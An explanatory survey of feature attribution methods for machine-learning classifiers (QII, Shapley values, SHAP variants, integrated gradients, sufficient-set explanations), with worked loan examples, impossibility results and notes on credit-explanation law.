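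These numbers also depend on the population. If 90% of applicants met each condition, the approved applicant's job would have a single influence of only 0.1, even though the model and the applicant are the same. A monitor that compares attributions over time would have to keep the reference dataset fixed, or an update to the dataset alone could raise an alarm.

The analyst can also take the replacement values from one chosen person instead of the population. If that person is an applicant who has neither condition, each of the approved applicant's conditions gets 1/2. Datta and colleagues suggest using this version to explain why the model treated one person differently from another.

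### The axioms behind the Shapley value

Shapley proved that his formula is the only one with four properties:

- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every set get the same value.
- Dummy: a feature that never adds anything gets zero.
- Completeness, which game theorists call efficiency: the values add up to the joint influence of all the features.
- Additivity: if one game is the sum of two others, each feature's value is the sum of its values in those two.

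Datta and colleagues accept the first three but write that additivity "makes little intuitive sense" for influence. It implies, for example, that multiplying $Q$ by a constant multiplies every influence by the same constant, which they find hard to justify. This is not very persuasive, since a lender who switches from fractions to percentages would expect every attribution to become a hundred times larger. Additivity is also useful when a lender averages the scores of two models and uses the expected score as $Q$, because the attributions for the combined score are then the averages of the two models' attributions.

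The doubt doesn't affect the numbers. In 1985 H. Young proved that the Shapley value is also the only formula with symmetry, completeness and monotonicity. Monotonicity means that if a feature adds at least as much to every set in one game as in another, its value in the first game is at least as high. Datta and colleagues prefer this justification. They argue that if gender has a consistently larger effect on one loan decision than on another, its reported influence should be larger too.

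Their suspicion of additivity may go back to an earlier paper. Datta, Datta and colleagues (2015), in *Influence in Classification via Cooperative Game Theory*, looked for a measure of a feature's influence over a whole dataset. Their symmetry axiom also covered a feature's values, so that swapping the labels "male" and "female" throughout the data must leave every influence unchanged. They proved that this axiom, together with dummy and additivity, forces every influence to be zero:

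1. Take a model that approves exactly one combination of values, and let $c$ be some feature's influence on it. By symmetry, $c$ is the same whichever combination the model approves.
2. Add up several such models, one for each value of the feature, with the other features fixed. The result doesn't depend on the feature, so by the dummy axiom the feature's influence is zero.
3. By additivity, this influence is also $c$ times the number of values, so $c$ must be zero.
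4. Every model is a weighted sum of these one-combination models, so the feature's influence is zero on all of them.

QII avoids this result because its symmetry axiom applies only between features. The 2015 paper instead dropped additivity, and its measure counts pairs of cases that differ in one feature and in the outcome. Real datasets contain few such pairs, so the measure can give zero influence on them, as *Axiomatic Characterization of Data-Driven Influence Measures for Classification* (Sliwinski, Strobel and Zick, 2019) points out. QII constructs the missing cases and runs the model on them.

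The Banzhaf index, a measure of voting power, is an alternative to averaging over orders. It gives every set of other features the same weight, and its values need not add up to the joint influence. It equals the Shapley value when there are only two features. If a loan required three independent conditions, each met by half of applicants, an approved applicant's joint influence would be 7/8. Each condition's Shapley value would be 7/24, and its Banzhaf index would be 9/32, for a Banzhaf total of 27/32. Datta and colleagues accept that the choice between such measures is partly normative.

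### The income and arrests experiments

Datta and colleagues tested QII on the census data and on a US survey of people born between 1980 and 1984. They used the survey to train classifiers that predict whether someone had a history of arrests, as a stand-in for predictive policing. No lender or police force was using these classifiers.

The first experiment compared QII with correlation. The researchers trained four kinds of classifier on each dataset, once with gender as an input and once without. The ranges below cover all four kinds:

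| | Income data | Arrests data |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of gender with decision, gender included | 0.213–0.220 | 0.247–0.265 |
| Correlation of gender with decision, gender left out | 0.215–0.218 | 0.253–0.260 |
| Average QII of gender, gender included | 0.012–0.044 | 0.109–0.149 |
| Average QII of gender, gender left out | 0 | 0 |

The correlations barely changed, because the classifiers could partly infer gender from other inputs. This is strong evidence that correlation can't show whether a model uses an input. It is weaker evidence for QII, which is zero here by definition because replacing an input the model never receives can't change its output.

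Another experiment tested the non-zero values. The researchers assigned people random ZIP codes and made some of the codes discriminatory, so that every member of the protected group in those ZIP codes automatically got a negative decision. As the share of discriminatory codes grew, the influence of gender on the income decisions rose almost in proportion, while the influence of marital status fell. The researchers had built in the discrimination, so they knew that the influence of gender should rise.

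They also measured which inputs produced the gap between groups. In the income data, randomly replacing marital status narrowed the gap between men and women by 0.09, more than the 0.07 for replacing gender itself. Replacing a person's role in the household widened it by 0.09. In the arrests data, replacing drug history widened the gap between racial groups by 0.08, so the classifier's use of drug history was making its decisions more equal. (The paper's discussion of these results reverses the sign in its own definition, and a "negative influence" there means that replacement narrows the gap.)

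Datta and colleagues infer that a classifier would be fairer without the gap-widening inputs. That holds if the rest of the model stays the same, but a lender who drops an input will usually train a new model, which can rely more on related inputs, so the result is hard to predict. When Datta and colleagues retrained the four income classifiers without gender in their first experiment, their measure of disparity rose for two and fell for the other two.

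### Three personal reports

The paper also gives Shapley values for three people who got surprising decisions from a decision forest. One of them, Mr. X, is a 23-year-old from Vietnam with capital gains of $14,344, and the income classifier put him in the low-income class. The inputs that counted most against him were his marital status, his role in the household and his education. He might suspect that his ethnicity or country of origin had counted against him, because only 2.1% of people in the data with gains above $10,000 have low incomes.

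The classifier also predicted a low income for Mr. Y, who works in fishing and has only a preschool education, despite his capital gains of $41,310. His occupation counted most against him. The paper says his low level of education was not very important, but the dataset records education twice, as a label ("Preschool") and as a number (1). In the chart of his Shapley values, the label is near the favourable end, while the number is second to occupation at the unfavourable end. Replacing both fields together would show how much education mattered.

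Mr. Z had no history of drug use or smoking, yet the arrests classifier gave him a positive prediction. The main influences were that he is Black, was born in 1984 and is male. This is the most useful of the three reports because it shows that the model uses race to predict arrests, which an auditor would want to know even if the predictions were accurate.

QII never uses the true outcome, so Mr. X's attributions would be the same whether his real income was low or high. The paper did not test whether unusual attributions go with wrong decisions, and it did not test the reports on readers.

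### Samples, running time and privacy

Exact Shapley values require an impractical number of model runs, so QII estimates them from random samples. To keep an estimated probability within $\varepsilon$ of the true value, except with probability $\delta$, it is enough to take

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

samples. For an error of 0.01 with 95% confidence, this is about 18,400, however large the dataset is. Datta and colleagues used a looser version of the bound and took 37,000.

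Producing a report of one person's Shapley values took 6.9 seconds for a logistic regression and 9.3 seconds for a decision forest, on an ordinary 2016 computer with 4 GB of memory. For a support vector machine, a classifier that compares each input with many training examples, it took 2,522 seconds, or about 42 minutes. A lender can wait that long before sending a refusal letter, but even 6.9 seconds would be too slow for a monitor in a moving car.

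Published influences could also leak information about the people in the dataset. Datta and colleagues address this with differential privacy, which guarantees that adding or changing one person's record barely affects the published result. They add random noise in proportion to the largest change that one record could cause. For influences on one person's decision, that change is 1 divided by the number of records, so with about 32,000 records the noise is negligible.

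Group disparity is harder to protect because each record affects the result more in a small group. The paper treats a result as useless if the noise exceeds 0.005. This would almost never happen for the 3,124 Black people in the income data, but it would happen about 8% of the time for the 311 people listed as American Indian or Eskimo and 13% of the time for the 271 listed as "Other". Audits would therefore be least precise for small minorities, who may have good reason to want them.

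### What kind of cause QII measures

Datta and colleagues call QII a causal measure, which is correct for the model, because the analyst changes an input, leaves the others alone and observes the output. But the analyst changes only a field in a record. If Mr. X went back to school, his occupation and working hours might also change, and the model would respond to all of these changes together. QII's measure of education's influence leaves out these indirect effects, so it doesn't tell him how much further schooling would help. The paper nevertheless says one use of such reports is to advise people on how to reverse a decision.

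The changed records may also describe impossible people. Sliwinski and colleagues note that, with medical records for men and women, a method that alters inputs might give the classifier records of pregnant men. In the income data, replacing only the numerical version of education can produce someone with a preschool education and a university graduate's score. As with LIME's perturbations, the model's answers for such records may be arbitrary but still affect the explanation. Drawing replacements only from people with similar records would avoid most impossible combinations, but correlations between inputs would again affect the results.

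Sliwinski and colleagues avoid artificial records by never running the classifier. Their method compares a person with everyone else in the dataset and finds the direction in which people with the same decision tend to lie. This works without access to the classifier, but it can't distinguish inputs the classifier uses from inputs that only correlate with its decisions. At the moving company, it would usually give gender some influence even though the classifier ignores gender, because men and women get different decisions. An auditor who wants to know which inputs the classifier uses has to run it on changed inputs and accept that some may be unrealistic.

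### From influential inputs to proxies

A model can discriminate without receiving a protected characteristic if it relies on a proxy, such as a postcode that largely reveals ethnicity. *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), by some of the QII researchers, scores a proxy from 0 to 1 on the strength of its association with the protected information ($\varepsilon$) and on its influence on the output, measured as in QII ($\delta$). A proxy is a problem only when both are high. For example, a postcode that reveals ethnicity but hardly affects decisions has a low $\delta$. The paper treats the model as a program and reports finding more proxy uses than a simple procedure that removes every input associated with the protected information.

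At the moving company, lifting ability would score high on both scales, even though the company may have a good reason to use it. *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) therefore leaves people to judge whether a proxy is discriminatory, and offers algorithms that remove unacceptable proxies from a trained model.

Quantitative input influence is harder to apply to networks that process images or speech, because a single pixel means little by itself and replacing it with one from another photograph explains almost nothing. Datta and colleagues left such inputs to future work in 2016. An analyst would have to measure the influence of larger parts of the input, or of quantities that the network computes internally.

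### Legal duties to explain a decision

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people refused credit to the specific reasons, which lenders give in an adverse-action notice. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a circular in 2022 on how this duty applies to complex algorithms, but withdrew it on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The withdrawal did not repeal the Act. In the European Union, the Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 on the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the judgment, published by BAILII, the General Data Protection Regulation entitles people in her position to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough.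 The Court suggested that it could be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the result. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. It covers significant decisions based on most of the high-risk systems in the Act's Annex III, which includes credit scoring, but only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives its start date as 2 August 2026, and the amendments that took effect a week earlier do not change that date. However, the amending regulation, on EUR-Lex, postpones until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk, so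 it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before then.

Attributions can help with these duties but do not fulfil them. A lender could use the most negative Shapley values to choose the reasons for an adverse-action notice, but it would still have to put them into words, and a different reference population could change their order. The Court's suggestion calls for the more direct method of rerunning the model with particular changes and reporting which ones alter the decision. For the loan applicant with neither a job nor a high income, the useful explanation is that approval requires both, which two values of −1/8 don't convey. Attributions also cannot describe the AI system's role in the wider procedure, such as whether an employee reviewed its output. They must also come from the model that made the decision. Dun & Bradstreet had told its customer that it gave certain data "equal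 weighting" and reported a score that suggested very good credit, while the phone company treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

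## SHAP and integrated gradients: dividing a prediction among its inputs

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) takes the difference between a model's output for one input and its average output, and uses the Shapley value to divide that difference among the features. Integrated gradients takes the difference between the model's outputs for the actual input and a baseline input, such as a black image, and divides it among the features by adding up the model's gradients along the path from the baseline to the actual input. In both methods, the attributions add up to the difference being divided, a property called completeness that LIME lacks. Both also require the user to decide what it means for a feature to be absent, and the attributions change with that decision.

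### Shapley values of a model's output

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, noticed that six existing methods, including LIME and QII, explain a prediction with the same kind of sum:

$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i z'_i$$

Here $M$ is the number of features, $z'_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent, and $\phi_i$ is the feature's attribution. Lundberg and Lee asked for three properties:

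- Local accuracy: when every feature is present, the sum equals the model's output.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the input gets zero.
- Consistency: this is Young's monotonicity, so a change to the model that makes a feature matter more never lowers its attribution.

By Young's theorem, only the Shapley value has all three. To apply it, they defined the value of a set of features $S$ as the output one would expect from knowing only those features of the input $x$:

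$$v(S) = E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$$

The SHAP values are the Shapley values for this $v$, and they add up to $f(x) - E[f(X)]$.

SHAP measures the effect of learning features' values rather than replacing them, as QII does. If absent features take random values from the population and QII's quantity of interest is the model's output, the two methods give the same Shapley values. The approved loan applicant's job and income therefore get 3/8 each again. Lundberg and Lee added the link to the other methods and, through it, faster ways to compute the values.

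Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, show why consistency matters with two small decision trees for the risk of a disease. The original tree gives a risk of 80 to people with both a fever and a cough and 0 to everyone else. This is the loan rule in different units. The modified tree adds 10 points for anyone with a cough. An older method, named after its author Saabas, follows a person's path down the tree and credits each change in the average output to the feature tested at that point. For a person with both symptoms, the two methods give:

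| | Fever, Saabas | Cough, Saabas | Fever, SHAP | Cough, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tree | 20 | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Modified tree | 40 | 25 | 30 | 35 |

The modified tree relies more on the cough, but the Saabas method lowers the cough's credit from 40 to 25 because that tree tests the cough first. SHAP averages over both orders of the inputs and raises the cough's credit from 30 to 35.

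Lundberg and colleagues also showed the original tree to 34 people online and asked them to divide the 60-point rise above the average risk between the symptoms. An equal split was the most common answer. In 2017, Lundberg and Lee had tried a stranger rule, with a sickness score of 5 for one symptom and only 2 for both, and people's answers matched SHAP much better than LIME. These studies are evidence that people find Shapley's way of sharing credit natural when there are only a few inputs and they can see the rule, but they can't show that the numbers help anyone understand a model whose rule nobody can read.

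### KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP

An exact Shapley value requires the value of every subset of the features, and 30 features have more than a billion subsets. Lundberg and Lee's way round this, KernelSHAP, fits a linear model to samples as LIME does, but without a penalty for complexity and with these weights:

$$\pi(z') = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}$$

$|z'|$ is the number of features present. Lundberg and Lee proved that, with these weights, the coefficients of the regression over all subsets are exactly the Shapley values. The weight is infinite when no features or all features are present, which forces the linear model to be exact in those two cases and so guarantees completeness. Among the other subsets, those that are nearly empty or nearly full get the most weight. With ten features, a set of one or nine gets 70 times the weight of a set of five. LIME's weights, by contrast,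 fall as more of the input is removed.

For the approved loan applicant, the linear model must equal 1/4 when neither condition is known and 1 when both are, so its coefficients must add up to 3/4. The two sets with one known condition have equal weights and equal scores, so each coefficient is 3/8. The linear model predicts 5/8 for an applicant known to meet one condition, although the correct value is 1/2.

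In practice, KernelSHAP samples only some of the subsets. In tests on two decision trees, one that used 10 features and one that used 3 of 100, it needed fewer model runs than direct sampling of the Shapley formula to reach similar accuracy. Explaining image predictions still takes a lot of computation. Lundberg and Lee used 50,000 samples to explain a network's classification of a handwritten digit.

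TreeSHAP makes the calculation fast for decision trees and for models that add up many trees. A direct method finds the expected output for a set of known features by walking down each tree. It follows the input's branch at nodes that test a known feature, and at other nodes it follows both branches, weighting each by its share of the training cases. Repeating this for every subset takes time proportional to $TL2^M$, where $T$ is the number of trees, $L$ is the largest number of leaves in a tree, and $M$ is the number of features. TreeSHAP does all the walks together, recording as it descends what share of the subsets of each size would reach each branch. It tracks the sizes because they determine each subset's weight in the Shapley average. This reduces the time to the order of $TLD^2$, where $D$ is the depth of the deepest tree. With 100 features and a depth of 10, $2^M$ is about $10^{30}$,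 while $D^2$ is 100.

Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction from such a model with 1,000 trees in 0.08 seconds. TreeSHAP also uses no random samples, so two runs on the same input agree. Its speed and repeatability remove two of LIME's main drawbacks for a runtime monitor, but only for tree-based classifiers, which are common for tabular data and rare for camera images. For neural networks, Lundberg and Lee proposed Deep SHAP, which computes SHAP values for the network's simple components and combines them in a backward pass. It is faster than KernelSHAP but only approximate.

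### What it means for a feature to be absent

A model usually can't run with a feature missing, so something has to stand in for it. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, list three standard choices. In the formulas, $\bar S$ is the set of absent features and $x'$ is a fixed reference input:

| Absent features take | Value of a set $S$ | Job and income, approved applicant |
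|---|---|---|
| The values of one reference case | $f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})$ | 1/2 each, if the reference has neither |
| Values from random members of the population | $E[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$ | 3/8 each |
| Values from members who share the known features | $E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$ | 3/8 each |

The values of 1/2 explain why the model approved the applicant but would refuse someone with neither condition, while the values of 3/8 explain why the applicant's score is above the population's average. A lender has to decide which comparison an applicant is asking about.

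Any method that satisfies completeness must compare the prediction with a baseline. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves this with a model that outputs the same value, say 5, for every input. No feature has any effect, so every attribution should be zero, but without a baseline the attributions would have to add up to 5.

The last two rows of the table agree because job and income are independent in the loan example. When features are related, drawing the absent values independently of the known ones (independent replacement) can give very different results from drawing them conditionally on the known ones (conditional replacement). Suppose a model simply outputs the reading of sensor A, which is 1 half of the time and 0 otherwise. Sensor B always shows the same reading, and the model ignores it. When both sensors show 1, the expected outputs are:

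| Known | Independent replacement | Conditional replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Sensor A | 1 | 1 |
| Sensor B | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With independent replacement, sensor A adds 1/2 in either order and sensor B adds nothing, so the attributions are 1/2 and 0. With conditional replacement, knowing one sensor's reading reveals the other's, so whichever sensor comes first adds 1/2 and the other adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders, each gets 1/4.

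Independent replacement suits someone who wants to know which inputs the model uses. If sensor B broke and showed 0, the output would stay the same, but the attribution of 1/4 from conditional replacement would suggest otherwise. Conditional replacement would also give gender some of the credit at the moving company, whose classifier ignores gender. It is also hard to compute, since it requires cases that share all the known values, and a dataset with many features may contain none. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) reports that independent replacement is more widely used because of this difficulty, although Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP conditionally and treated independence as a simplification. TreeSHAP falls between the two. Its formula is conditional, but it averages only over the tree's own branches,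 so it would give sensor B zero if the tree never tested it.

The argument for conditional replacement is that it runs the model only on inputs that occur in the data. Independent replacement also runs it on inputs where the two sensors show different readings, which never happens. A model that reads sensor B and ignores sensor A would make the same decision in every real case, yet independent replacement would attribute 0 to A and 1/2 to B, the reverse of the other model's attributions. Someone studying how decisions relate to the data may not need to distinguish the two models.

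A more serious objection is that a model's behaviour on impossible inputs can hide what it does on real ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues constructed a function of two features for data points that all lie on a ring. The function varies with one of them, but that feature's SHAP value is zero everywhere on the ring, because the function's values off the ring cancel its effect. They note that other researchers had used the same weakness to make an unfair model look fair. Scientists often average absolute SHAP values over a dataset and discard features with a small average, so this flaw could make them drop a feature that matters.

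To fix this, they shuffle each column of the data separately before computing the SHAP values. They proved that if a feature's average SHAP value is small on the shuffled data, removing the feature has little effect on the model on that data. The guarantee also holds for KernelSHAP, no matter how badly it approximates the true Shapley values.

Related features also cause a problem when a lender retrains a model. If two features carry nearly the same information, one training run may produce a model that relies on the first, and the next run a model that relies on the second. A feature ranking that is faithful to each model must then change between runs. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly related, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once, where "complete" means that it ranks every pair of features. An alarm based on a change in the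 ranking could therefore go off after a routine retraining.

### Integrated gradients

A gradient at the input describes only small changes, which can be misleading when the score levels off. If a network is already certain that a photograph shows a dog, small changes to the dog's ears may hardly affect the score, although the score would be low without them. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, deals with this by averaging the gradient along the way from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, give the formula as

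$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the point $x' + \alpha(x-x')$ moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral averages the gradient for feature $i$ over this line, and the factor in front is the feature's change from baseline to input. The attributions sum to the total change in $f$ along the line, $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness.

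The lender's rule jumps from 0 to 1 and has no useful gradient, but the product $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ gives the same results when each condition is 0 or 1, and it is smooth in between. Take the baseline $(0,0)$ and the approved applicant $(1,1)$. On the line between them both values equal $\alpha$. The gradient for the job is $x_2$, which is also $\alpha$ there, so

$$\mathrm{IG}_{\text{job}} = (1-0)\int_0^1 \alpha \, d\alpha = \frac{1}{2}$$

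and income gets the same. The gradient at the input would have given 1 for each condition, as removing one at a time does, and the gradient at the baseline would have given 0 for each. One can also use every member of the population as a baseline and average the results. For the product this gives 3/8 each, the same as SHAP with a population reference.

The two methods don't always agree. The function $x_1 x_2^2$ also matches the lender's rule for all four combinations of 0 and 1, so SHAP still gives 1/2 to each condition when the reference has neither. Integrated gradients gives 1/3 to the job and 2/3 to the income, because it evaluates the function at points such as $(0.5, 0.5)$, which don't correspond to any applicant. Its split also depends on the path from the reference to the input. If the path added the job first and then the income, the income would get all the credit for the product.

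The baseline can also hide features that matter. If the baseline is a black image, every black pixel in the input gets zero attribution, because the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is zero. For example, a network might distinguish a white 3 from a white 8 on a black background by the gaps on the left of the 3. The pixels in those gaps would get zero attribution, even if the classification depended on them.

Integrated gradients take much less time to compute than KernelSHAP. Software approximates the integral with a sum over a few points on the line. With 20 points, an explanation takes 20 backward passes, however many pixels the image has.

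### A limit on what complete attributions can reveal

If income has a positive SHAP or integrated gradients attribution, an applicant cannot safely conclude that earning more would raise the score. Nor can a doctor safely conclude that the model ignores a watermark on an X-ray because its attribution is zero. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that these conclusions are unsafe for any method that has completeness and linearity, as both of these methods do. Linearity here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

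The theorem concerns a user who sees only the attributions and has to choose between two descriptions of how the output responds when one feature changes a little. For example, the null hypothesis might be that the score rises with income, and the alternative that it falls. Specificity is the probability that the user keeps the null hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that the user rejects it when the alternative is true. Both are worst cases, so they refer to the model on which the user does worst. The theorem makes two assumptions:

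1. The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the reference distribution includes some values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about.
2. The class of possible models is rich. Whatever a model does inside the neighbourhood, the class must contain versions that continue outside it in various piecewise linear ways. Neural networks of moderate size with the common ReLU activation, which produces piecewise linear functions, satisfy this.

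Under these assumptions,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A user who ignores the attributions and flips a coin gets 1/2 for both, which is already as good as the bound allows.

An example with a single feature shows why. The feature is spread evenly between −1 and 1, its current value is 0.1, and the user asks about the neighbourhood from −0.1 to 0.3. With only one feature, completeness makes the attribution equal to the output at 0.1 minus the average output. For the rising model $f(x) = x$ this is 0.1 − 0 = 0.1, and for the falling model $f(x) = -x$ it is −0.1. Lowering the falling model's output by an average of 0.25 outside the neighbourhood, where 80% of the values lie, reduces its average output from 0 to −0.2 and changes the attribution to −0.1 + 0.2 = 0.1. The two models now have the same attribution, but one rises around the current value and the other falls. The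 example extends to more features by using models that depend on only one of them, and linearity reduces the problem to this case.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether attributions fail on models people actually train, since a worst-case theorem does not show that. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output more than lowering the feature would, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. LIME, plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, did much better than chance on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did on the image datasets.

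SHAP measures how much each input moves the score from the average, which makes the results less surprising. A rich applicant's income can have a large positive attribution because it lifts the score far above the average, even if the score stops rising at a much lower income. The attribution is correct, but it does not show the applicant how a change in income would affect the score. The theorem also does not establish whether unusual attributions tend to accompany wrong decisions.

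Bilodeau and colleagues' own answer is to ask the model directly. To find out whether the output depends on a feature, one can try random values of that feature and see whether the output moves. This never reports a dependence that does not exist. If the output can change at most $L$ times as fast as the feature, the chance of detecting a change of size $\varepsilon$ within a range $\delta$ after $n$ tries is at least

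$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

For a 1% change in the output, a 5% range and $L = 1$, five tries are enough for a 92% chance. The number of model runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that have to change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that a chance above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs. One also has to know $L$, which is difficult for a large network. But for a question about a single feature, a few direct queries take less computation than KernelSHAP and come with a guarantee.

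Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion from a different starting point in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They call an explanation informative if it rules out some of the predictions the model could otherwise have made on other inputs. In a version revised in November 2026, they prove that SHAP values with independent replacement are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, because a deep enough tree can make any predictions on a finite set of other inputs and still have the same SHAP values at the input in question. The SHAP values become informative if the user knows a limit on the tree's depth, so knowing how simple a model is may matter as much as having the explanation.

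### Irrelevant features with larger scores than relevant ones

Xuanxiang Huang, Joao Marques-Silva and their co-workers make a more specific criticism, using a definition of importance based on logic. They call a set of features sufficient for a decision if fixing those features at their current values guarantees the decision, whatever values the others take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature makes it insufficient. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

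Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with two features that are 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally likely:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 |

For the input (1, 1), fixing $x_1 = 1$ guarantees an output of 1 whatever the value of $x_2$, so $x_1$ is relevant and $x_2$ is not. The average output is 3/4 when neither input is known and 5/4 when only $x_2 = 1$ is known. If $x_1$ comes first, it raises the expected output from 3/4 to 1. If it comes second, it lowers the expected output from 5/4 to 1. The two effects cancel, so $x_1$ gets a SHAP value of 0, while the irrelevant $x_2$ gets 1/4.

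In *Explainability is Not a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang describe a college's model that predicts how many extra-curricular activities each student takes up. It predicts one activity for every honours student, so honours status alone determines the prediction for those students. Yet for an honours student from a town who studies sciences, honours status has a SHAP value of 0, while studying sciences gets −1/2 and coming from a town gets 1/12. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that for any number of features from four upwards, there are yes-or-no functions for which an irrelevant feature has the largest absolute SHAP value. Létoffé and colleagues also describe continuous models for which SHAP values have the same fault.

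A defender of SHAP can answer that the two approaches measure different things. In the two-feature example, learning that $x_2 = 1$ raises the expected output as long as $x_1$ is unknown. The loan example mildly shows the same effect. For the applicant with a job but a low income, the low income is sufficient for the refusal and the job is irrelevant, yet the job's Shapley value is 1/8. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) replies that earlier work on Shapley explanations interpreted a value of zero as no influence on the prediction, and that the examples disprove this interpretation.

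That reply is right that a feature can have a SHAP value of zero and still affect a decision. But the examples do not show that SHAP miscalculates the quantity it defines, or how often the problem arises in trained models.

*The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the fault entirely to the choice of $v(S)$ and keeps the Shapley formula. In its corrected version, $v(S)$ is 1 if the set $S$ is sufficient for the decision and 0 if it isn't. In the two-feature example this gives 1 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$. For the loan applicants the corrected scores are:

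| Applicant has | Decision | Job | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Approved | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Job only | Refused | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | Refused | 1/2 | 1/2 |

A feature now gets zero exactly when it is irrelevant, but the scores lose some detail. They are the same for the applicant with both conditions, who needed both, and the applicant with neither, for whom lacking either one was enough. They also don't reflect how much or how often the model's score changes. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva, 2025) recovers some of the detail by also giving credit for sets that are not sufficient. Its scores measure how much a feature helps to exclude adversarial examples, here meaning changed inputs that would get a different decision.

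Létoffé and colleagues compared the corrected scores, computed by a tool called nuSHAP, with ordinary SHAP on eleven datasets. They scored how well the two rankings agreed on the top five features, from 0 to 1. They conclude that there is essentially no correlation, but agreement varied widely between datasets. Whether SHAP values were ranked by absolute size, as is usual, or with their signs, average agreement was about 0.84 on the small iris flower dataset and 0.7 on a simple logic problem, but below 0.25 on several larger tables and 0 on handwritten digits. The choice between the two definitions therefore seems to matter most when there are many features, which is when a user most needs help.

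### Sets of features proven to be sufficient

Minimal sufficient sets can also serve as explanations by themselves, without any scores. The literature calls them abductive explanations. For an input $v$ and a classifier $\kappa$, a set $S$ is sufficient if

$$\forall x:\; x_S = v_S \;\Rightarrow\; \kappa(x) = \kappa(v)$$

If $S$ is sufficient, every input that matches $v$ on the features in $S$ gets the same decision as $v$. The approved loan applicant has only one minimal sufficient set, which contains both conditions. The applicant who meets neither condition has two, one containing only the missing job and the other containing only the low income.

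The same logic yields contrastive explanations, which are minimal sets of features that could change the decision if they were free to vary. For the applicant with neither condition, the only such set is job and income together, so changing just one of them would not change the decision.

Anchors, a related method, also explains decisions with rules, but it accepts a rule that holds for only most of the inputs it covers. Günther and colleagues show that, for trees of unlimited depth, a rule that holds for 99% of the inputs it covers is uninformative in their sense, because the exceptions could be anywhere. A rule with no exceptions remains informative however complex the tree is.

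To find one minimal sufficient set, a program can start with all the features and try to remove them one at a time:

1. Leave one feature free and keep the rest of the current set fixed.
2. Ask a verifier whether any values of the free features would change the decision.
3. If none would, drop the feature for good. Otherwise, put it back.
4. Go on to the next feature until every one has had its turn.

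A 28-by-28-pixel image of a digit would need 784 such questions. A decision can have many minimal sufficient sets, and the one the program finds depends on the order in which it tries the features. Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe methods for the harder problem of finding the best set by a chosen measure, such as the number of features.

How long each question takes to answer depends on the classifier. For decision trees and some other simple families, programs can find a minimal sufficient set in time that grows only moderately with the model's size. Deciding whether a particular feature belongs to any such set is harder. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) notes that this is NP-hard even for some very simple classifiers, so an efficient general method probably doesn't exist. The same difficulty applies to computing any score that gives zero to exactly the irrelevant features, including the corrected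 SHAP scores.

For neural networks, each question is a verification problem, like proving that small changes to an image can't alter its class. Complete verifiers always reach an answer but handle only smaller networks. Incomplete verifiers, which calculate bounds on the network's outputs, scale better but sometimes give no answer. If a program keeps the feature whenever that happens, the final set is still sufficient, though it may be larger than necessary. Because this kind of certification takes a lot of computation, Kwiatkowska and Zhang recommend reserving it for safety- or security-critical uses.

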